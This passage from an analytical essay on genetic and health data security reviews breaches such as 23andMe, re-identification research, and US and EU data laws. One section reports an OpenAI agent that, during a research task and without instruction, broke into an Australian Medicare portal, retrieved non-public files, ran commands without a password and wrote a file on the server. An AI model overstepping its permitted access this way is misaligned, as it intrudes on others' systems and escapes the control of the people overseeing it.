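The public record contains much more about stolen data. In February 2015 Anthem, an American health insurer, announced that hackers had broken into a database, later found to hold records of 78.8 million people. They took names, birth dates, addresses, Social Security numbers and employment details. Anthem found no evidence that they took diagnoses or test results, and the hackers did not steal genomes.

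An investigation of the Anthem breach for US state insurance regulators concluded, with medium confidence, that the hacker was working for a foreign government. In 2019 US prosecutors charged two members of a hacking group based in China but did not accuse them of working for the Chinese state. The case supports the claim that health companies hold data that capable hackers want. It provides little evidence about genetic data, because the attackers could have found much the same information at a bank or a large employer.

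In November 2016 someone broke into the patient app of Quest Diagnostics, a company that runs medical laboratories, and obtained the records of about 34,000 people, including names, birth dates and laboratory results. Quest sells genetic tests as well as ordinary blood tests, so a few of those results may have been genetic, but the company did not say whether any were. It reported no sign of misuse. Even a stolen genetic result would usually cover only one or a few genes, far less than a genome.

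In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a recall of about 465,000 pacemakers made by Abbott, because someone nearby with the right equipment could change their settings or drain their batteries. Patients kept their pacemakers and could have the software updated at a clinic in a few minutes. The agency knew of no patients harmed by such an attack.

From earlier updates, Abbott estimated that the update would make about 0.003% of devices stop working completely, or about 14 devices if all 465,000 patients accepted it. The agency therefore told patients to discuss the update with their doctors. The recall is strong evidence for Matwyshyn's concern about code that can injure, because hundreds of thousands of people depended on devices with the flaw. It is weaker evidence for Pauwels and Denton's concern, because the flaw affected control of the device and nobody is known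 to have used it to collect data.

### The 23andMe breach

The breach that best fits their argument happened in 2023 at 23andMe, the home DNA testing company. The intruder tried passwords stolen from other websites, which worked for customers who had reused them. The break-ins lasted about five months before the company noticed.

According to 23andMe, the intruder entered about 14,000 accounts, or 0.1% of its roughly 14 million customers. Many of these customers had joined DNA Relatives, a feature that shows people profiles of others who share some of their DNA. Through it, the intruder reached about 5.5 million profiles. Another 1.4 million people had information exposed through a related family tree feature. That makes 6.9 million people, and

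6,900,000 ÷ 14,000 ≈ 493.

The intruder entered one account in a thousand and through them reached about half of the company's customers. Each of those accounts exposed about 490 other people on average.

The ratio could have been higher. A standard account listed up to about 1,500 relatives, so 14,000 lists with no names in common could have held 21 million names, more than the company had customers. But the lists overlapped, and not everyone had joined the feature.

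For most of the 6.9 million people, the breach exposed profile information, not DNA sequences. A typical DNA Relatives profile included a display name and the share of DNA the person had in common with a match, and sometimes a location, birth year or ancestry report. The owners of the 14,000 accounts were more exposed, because their accounts could contain health reports and raw genetic data.

The seller's offers on a criminal forum included lists of people with Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry and of people with Chinese ancestry. Pauwels had warned that genetic data could help someone target particular populations, though she was thinking of pathogens. A list of names and locations sorted by ancestry is much cruder than a targeted pathogen, but it could still put people in danger.

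A strong password would have protected a customer's own account but not the profile that relatives could see. This is the clearest support for the view that genetic data needs different protection from most other personal data. The breach also shows that a thief may need little technology, since reused passwords were enough and AI played no known part.

### Finding a name from relatives, faces and heartbeats

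Relatives can also expose someone who never joined a database. In a 2018 paper in Science, Yaniv Erlich and colleagues studied the DNA of 1.28 million people who had used consumer tests. Erlich was then chief science officer of MyHeritage, the genealogy company that supplied the data. For about 60% of people of European descent, a search found a third cousin (someone who shares a pair of great-great-grandparents) or a closer relative.

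A third cousin is still a long way from a name, so the team estimated how far ordinary facts would narrow the search:

1. A match of this kind leaves about 850 possible people.
2. Knowing where the person lives to within about 100 miles rules out 57% of them, which leaves about 365.
3. Knowing their age to within five years rules out 91% of those, which leaves about 33.
4. Knowing their sex halves the number again, to about 16.

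A genealogist could use public records to check 16 people. To test the method, the team identified an anonymous woman within a day from her genome in a public research collection. They estimated that a database covering about 2% of a population could provide a third-cousin match for nearly everyone in that population. The results apply best to Americans of European descent, who used these services most. A searcher also needs a sample or a copy of the target's DNA to begin with. The police had this when they used relatives' DNA to find the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer, in April 2018.

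In 2021 Rajagopal Venkatesaramani, Bradley Malin and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik tested whether an anonymous genome could be matched to a picture of its owner, using ordinary public photographs instead of high-quality 3D images. They concluded that the risk for most people was probably much smaller than earlier studies had implied. Better AI models may have raised the risk since. But the database of Chinese students' faces and genomes that worried Pauwels and Denton would not depend on such matching, because whoever built it collected both from the same people.

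The evidence on wearable devices is more worrying and bears most directly on the Internet of Bodies. In a 2023 review of 72 studies in The Lancet Digital Health, Lucy Chikwetu and colleagues found that researchers could typically identify people correctly 86–100% of the time from sensor data without names. For some sensors, including heart monitors, between one second and five minutes of recording was enough. To learn a person's name, however, an attacker needs another recording of that person already labelled with it. Removing names therefore protects people only as long as nobody has that second recording, and the companies that sell the devices often do.

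### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

The intruders in these breaches acted deliberately, but in June 2026 an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government health site without any known instruction to do so. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without its public models' usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

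The privacy damage seems to have been small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said the data was aggregated statistics and the agent had accessed no individual's medical data. OpenAI's own review also found no evidence of access to patient records.

Marles also said that the system had not been "in any way compromised". That is harder to accept, because OpenAI had told the government that its model found a way to run commands on the server without a password and created a small test file there. Nobody has reported that the model changed any health data. But the ability to write files on a health agency's server is closer to the tampering Pauwels feared than the ability only to read them.

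Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

In 2021 Pauwels listed states, non-state actors and their surrogates as possible attackers, and described them all as malicious. Her list does not include a company whose software breaks into a health system during routine research, perhaps without the company knowing. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, almost two months after the breach, following a review of billions of training and test runs. The company emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the agency's staff saw the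 message the following afternoon.

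## The safeguards they proposed and the laws that followed

Between 2017 and 2025, Pauwels and her co-authors suggested about a dozen safeguards. The most specific are in the 2017 brief, where Pauwels and Vidyarthi argued that the United States could not safely let the genomics industry regulate itself. They also feared that too many rules might weaken American companies and help China.

Pauwels and Denton added two broader proposals in their 2018 essay. In 2019, Pauwels's *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks* proposed a new UN body, and *Cyberbiosecurity*, by Richardson, Connell and colleagues, called for more work on digital threats to biology. Pauwels was one of the five co-authors of the latter. She helped to plan and revise it but did not write any of its sections. She wrote alone on the same subject in 2021 and returned to it in 2025 in *AI x Biotech* and *Cybersecuring the Modern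 Bioeconomy*, both for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation.

| Year | Authors | Proposal | Who would act | Harm addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Pauwels and Vidyarthi | Study of cybersecurity where AI meets genomics | Congress | Theft of genetic data |
| 2017 | Pauwels and Vidyarthi | Review of the health privacy and genetic discrimination laws | Congress, by implication | Loss of privacy, discrimination |
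| 2017 | Pauwels and Vidyarthi | Encryption standards for sequencing and storing genomes | Not stated | Hacking and espionage |
| 2017 | Pauwels and Vidyarthi | Analysis of whether people could own and trade their data | Wilson Center | Loss of control over data |
| 2017 | Pauwels and Vidyarthi | Cooperation with China | US government, chiefly the White House science office | A technological "Cold War", misuse of data |
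| 2018 | Pauwels and Denton | Open-source efforts | Not stated | Private control of genetic knowledge |
| 2018 | Pauwels and Denton | Shared international norms | A network of technologists, ethicists, policymakers, civil society and artists | Violations of basic rights |
| 2019 | Pauwels | A Global Foresight Observatory | United Nations | Unforeseen risks from combining AI with other technologies |
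| 2019 | Richardson and colleagues | Research, expert meetings and briefings for government agencies | Scientists and security experts | Digital attacks on biology |
| 2021 | Pauwels | Data authentication and verification | Policymakers and technologists | Tampering |
| 2025 | Pauwels | Norms, accountability and preparedness | International bodies | Cyberattacks, espionage, tampering |

Most of these proposals are for research or talks. Only the encryption standards and the 2021 proposal would directly change how a hospital or company handles someone's records. Some also conflict with each other. For instance, anyone can copy an open database, including the thieves and hostile states that Pauwels wanted to keep out.

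### Encryption and authentication

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A good encryption standard would make a copied database or a lost hard drive much less useful to a thief. It would not have stopped the 23andMe intruder, who logged in with customers' own passwords, because a website decrypts a customer's data for anyone who logs in as that customer.

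Genomes stay sensitive for decades, so their encryption has to last much longer than the encryption on a bank card number. A thief can copy an encrypted genome now and read it once someone breaks the method, even if the company has since re-encrypted its own copy with a better one. AI may shorten the wait if it helps people find weaknesses in current methods.

The "data-authentication and verification mechanisms" that Pauwels wanted in 2021 deal with tampering rather than theft. One common method is a digital signature. A CT scanner computes a short code from an image and signs it with a secret key. When a doctor opens the image, the hospital's software computes the code again, and if even one pixel has changed, the new code won't match the signed one.

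Checking digital signatures would have exposed the scan that Mirsky and colleagues altered on a hospital network, provided the scanner had signed it first. It would have helped less against the flaw that Sandia's researchers found, which let an attacker change DNA data during analysis. Analysis produces a new file, so the software might have signed the altered result.

### HIPAA, GINA and the sale of 23andMe

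Pauwels and Vidyarthi thought AI would strain two American laws. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 led to privacy rules for health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the contractors that handle their records. Those rules usually don't cover companies that sell DNA tests or fitness trackers directly to the public. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) of 2008 bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information against people, but it doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance.

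One question in the brief is whether it is ethical for an employer to ask how healthy a job applicant will be in ten years. GINA generally stops employers from demanding a DNA test, but an AI model could estimate future health from heart rate and sleep, without genetic information. Disability law limits the medical questions employers can ask applicants, though it is less clear how it applies to an estimate bought from a data company.

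Neither HIPAA nor GINA prevented 23andMe from selling its customers' DNA data and stored saliva, which is a more basic gap. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and sold both to the TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that its co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up, as Smalley (2026) reported in *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings*. Some states, including California, have their own genetic privacy laws, so a customer's protection depends partly on where they live.

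As in Matwyshyn's example of the bankrupt prosthesis maker, customers didn't choose who bought their data, though a research nonprofit is a less worrying buyer than an insurer.

The breach has also cost the company fairly little per person. In July 2026 a court approved a $46.75 million settlement for people with claims over the breach, according to Law360's *States Will Get $18M From 23andMe Ch. 11 For Data Breach*. A coalition of 42 attorneys general secured another $18 million. Vermont's share was $154,000, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Vermont AG joins multistate genetic data breach settlement in 23andMe bankruptcy* (2026). That is about $11 for each of the nearly 14,000 Vermonters affected.

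California sued separately. Stempel (2026), in *California cannot seek damages from 23andMe successor over 2023 data breach*, reported that a judge barred the state from seeking money because of the company's bankruptcy plan. In October the company nevertheless agreed to pay California $6 million, subject to the court's approval. With that included, the total is

($46.75 million + $18 million + $6 million) ÷ 6.9 million people ≈ $10 per person,

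and some of that money goes to the states.

The settlements also include some safeguards. Maundrill (2026) reported in *23andMe Faces New Security Mandates in $18m Data Breach Settlement* that the agreement with the 42 attorneys general requires better data protection. California's agreement preserves customers' right to have their data deleted and their samples destroyed. But deletion can't recall stolen copies or remove the DNA a customer shares with a relative who stays in the database.

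Shared DNA is also a problem for personal data ownership. Pauwels and Vidyarthi were interested in a system, based on the technology behind digital currencies, that would let people hold and trade their own medical data. But a person who sold their genome through it would also be selling information about siblings who had not agreed.

### Consent in European law

In their 2018 essay, Pauwels and Denton contrasted American law with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect that May. They wrote that the GDPR allows companies to collect and process data "if, and only if, valid consent is obtained". This is wrong, because consent is only one of six legal grounds. An organisation can also process data to carry out a contract, obey a law, protect someone's life, perform a public task or pursue a "legitimate interest" that the person's interests and rights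 don't outweigh.

Unless an exception applies, the GDPR bans the processing of genetic data, health data and biometric data used to identify people. The exceptions include explicit consent, medical care, public health and research. A hospital can therefore analyse a patient's genome for treatment without relying on consent.

The mistake makes European law sound as if it gives each person a veto. In a case like 23andMe's, the law's real advantage over American law is that it protects genetic data held by consumer companies as well as hospitals. It does not cover truly anonymous data, but research on finding people through their relatives' DNA suggests that few detailed genomic records would count as anonymous.

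### The bulk data rule

The US government responded mainly by restricting foreign access. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), usually called the bulk data rule, took effect in April 2025. It limits deals that would give "countries of concern", or companies and people tied to them, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. WashU's guidance for its researchers (2025) lists the countries as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

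The department's reasoning is close to Pauwels's. It says AI "amplifies the threat" from foreign access to data, and it warns of blackmail, espionage and the intimidation of dissidents. But its most detailed evidence is about location data rather than DNA. WIRED reporters bought phone data from an American broker and followed up to 189 devices inside a German air base that reportedly stores US nuclear weapons. Other journalists tracked presidents through a fitness app their bodyguards used.

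The fitness app is a good example of the Internet of Bodies creating a security risk, and it is more concrete than most examples in the 2018 essay. But the rule would be a poor remedy, because it covers commercial deals and can't stop a spy from looking at routes that an app displays online.

CFIUS, which made iCarbonX sell its stake in PatientsLikeMe, examines investments one at a time. The rule sets terms in advance for investments, and also for data sales and contracts with suppliers and employees, which CFIUS could not review.

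How much data counts as "bulk" depends on its type. Suppose an American start-up has a genome, a face scan and a year of heart readings from a wristband for each of 150 American volunteers, and wants a laboratory in Shenzhen to analyse all of it. The limits below for genomes and face scans come from the definition of *Bulk* in the Code of Federal Regulations, and the limit for health data comes from the law firm Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for "bulk data"*.

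| Data | Volunteers | Bulk if it covers more than | Bulk on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomes | 150 | 100 people | Yes |
| Face scans | 150 | 1,000 people | No |
| Heart readings | 150 | 10,000 people | No |

The genomes alone make the deal illegal, because the section on *Prohibited human 'omic data and human biospecimen transactions* (2025) bans access to bulk genomic data outright, even if the data is anonymised or encrypted. For some other data, the start-up could hire the laboratory if it met the government's security requirements.

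The start-up could send the face scans and heart readings without the genomes. It could also send all three kinds of data for 100 of the volunteers, but sending the same data for the other 50 to the same laboratory within 12 months would exceed the limit. The rule would not stop it from giving all 150 genomes to an American life insurer, though other laws or the volunteers' consent forms might.

Companies that make the restricted deals must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks what data is involved, who can access it and whether the security measures work. The rule doesn't require anyone to check whether a scan or genome has been altered, which was Pauwels's concern in 2021.

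### The BIOSECURE Act

President Trump signed the BIOSECURE Act on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act becomes law* (2026). The Act bars federal agencies from signing or renewing contracts with suppliers that use equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern" to do the work, and it also restricts grants. *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Sidley, lists laboratory instruments, their software, data storage and genealogical services among the things the Act covers.

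Earlier drafts named the companies, but the final version requires the White House budget office to publish a list within a year, drawing on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of Chinese military companies. In June 2026 that Pentagon list included BGI Group, MGI Tech, Complete Genomics and WuXi AppTec, a contractor that develops and makes drugs, according to Ropes & Gray's *Department of Defense Releases Updated 1260H List That Includes WuXi AppTec* (2026). By November the Pentagon had removed WuXi AppTec, according to Barrie's *Pentagon drops WuXi AppTec from Chinese military company list* (2026).

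That reversal supports a criticism by Jeremy Levin, a prominent figure in American biotechnology. He objected in European Biotechnology's *Trump administration tables new version of BIOSECURE Act* that officials could change or widen the restrictions without a new law, which would make it harder for international companies to comply. But a list fixed by Congress would be slow to correct if it named the wrong company.

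The Act will also take effect slowly. The ban begins 60 days after the government revises its purchasing rules, probably in 2027, and existing contracts may continue for five more years, according to Goodwin's *BIOSECURE Update 1260H List Released* (2026). Pauwels and Vidyarthi had worried about BGI and Complete Genomics but had not asked for a ban on either company.

### Restriction or cooperation

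They had asked for nearly the opposite. They wanted the White House science office to start talks with China on how both countries should use genomics and AI. They also wanted the government to explore ways of sharing genomic data between the two countries, as long as both protected privacy and prevented discrimination.

The United States has mostly added restrictions instead. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed further limits on American investment in biotechnology, AI and supercomputing in countries such as China, Tang reported. After the United States banned imports from BGI that month, China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" to protect its interests. This looks a lot like the technological Cold War that Pauwels and Vidyarthi warned against, although their description of genetic and computing research as part of a nation's "security arsenal" can also be used to argue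 for restrictions.

The best case for restriction is that genetic data can't be recalled once it has been shared. If an American laboratory shares a million genomes with a Chinese partner and relations between the two countries then collapse, the partner will still have them. A Chinese company can promise to protect the data, but an American court would struggle to enforce that promise against the Chinese state. China also limits exports of genetic data, so most of the data might flow from the United States to China.

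The best case for cooperation is medical. A variant that causes a rare disease might appear in three American families and five Chinese ones, and either group alone may be too small for researchers to be confident about the cause. Joint projects would also give American scientists some influence over how their Chinese partners handle data.

Restrictions directly limit publicly funded research. Since 24 October 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has barred scientists from sending samples from Americans to countries of concern if NIH money supported the work. The ban applies even to samples that don't identify anyone, according to UC Irvine's *Federal Requirements*. It has no minimum quantity, so it covers even one tube of blood, as Ropes & Gray's *National Institutes of Health Announces New Restrictions* (2025) explains. The few exceptions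 include work that federal law or international agreements require.

The bulk data rule exempts work done under federal grants, but only within the terms of the grant. In one example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a research institution with a federal grant for genomic research hires a laboratory tied to a country of concern. The contract is not exempt because the grant did not cover it. The rule covers samples as well as files, and the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Data Security Program* warns researchers that even fairly small collections could fall under it.

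It is hard to say how much research these measures will prevent. Moreau's comparison of UK Biobank with China's Kadoorie Biobank suggests that tight control can prevent a great deal of it. The United States should lose less than China, because American scientists can still share data with colleagues in Britain or Japan.

For some questions, each country could compromise by keeping its genomes at home, running the same program on them and exchanging only totals, such as how many people with a disease carry a particular variant. This would work for many statistical studies, though less well for very rare diseases, where a total of one or two people could identify a patient. Each side would also have to trust the other to report its totals honestly.
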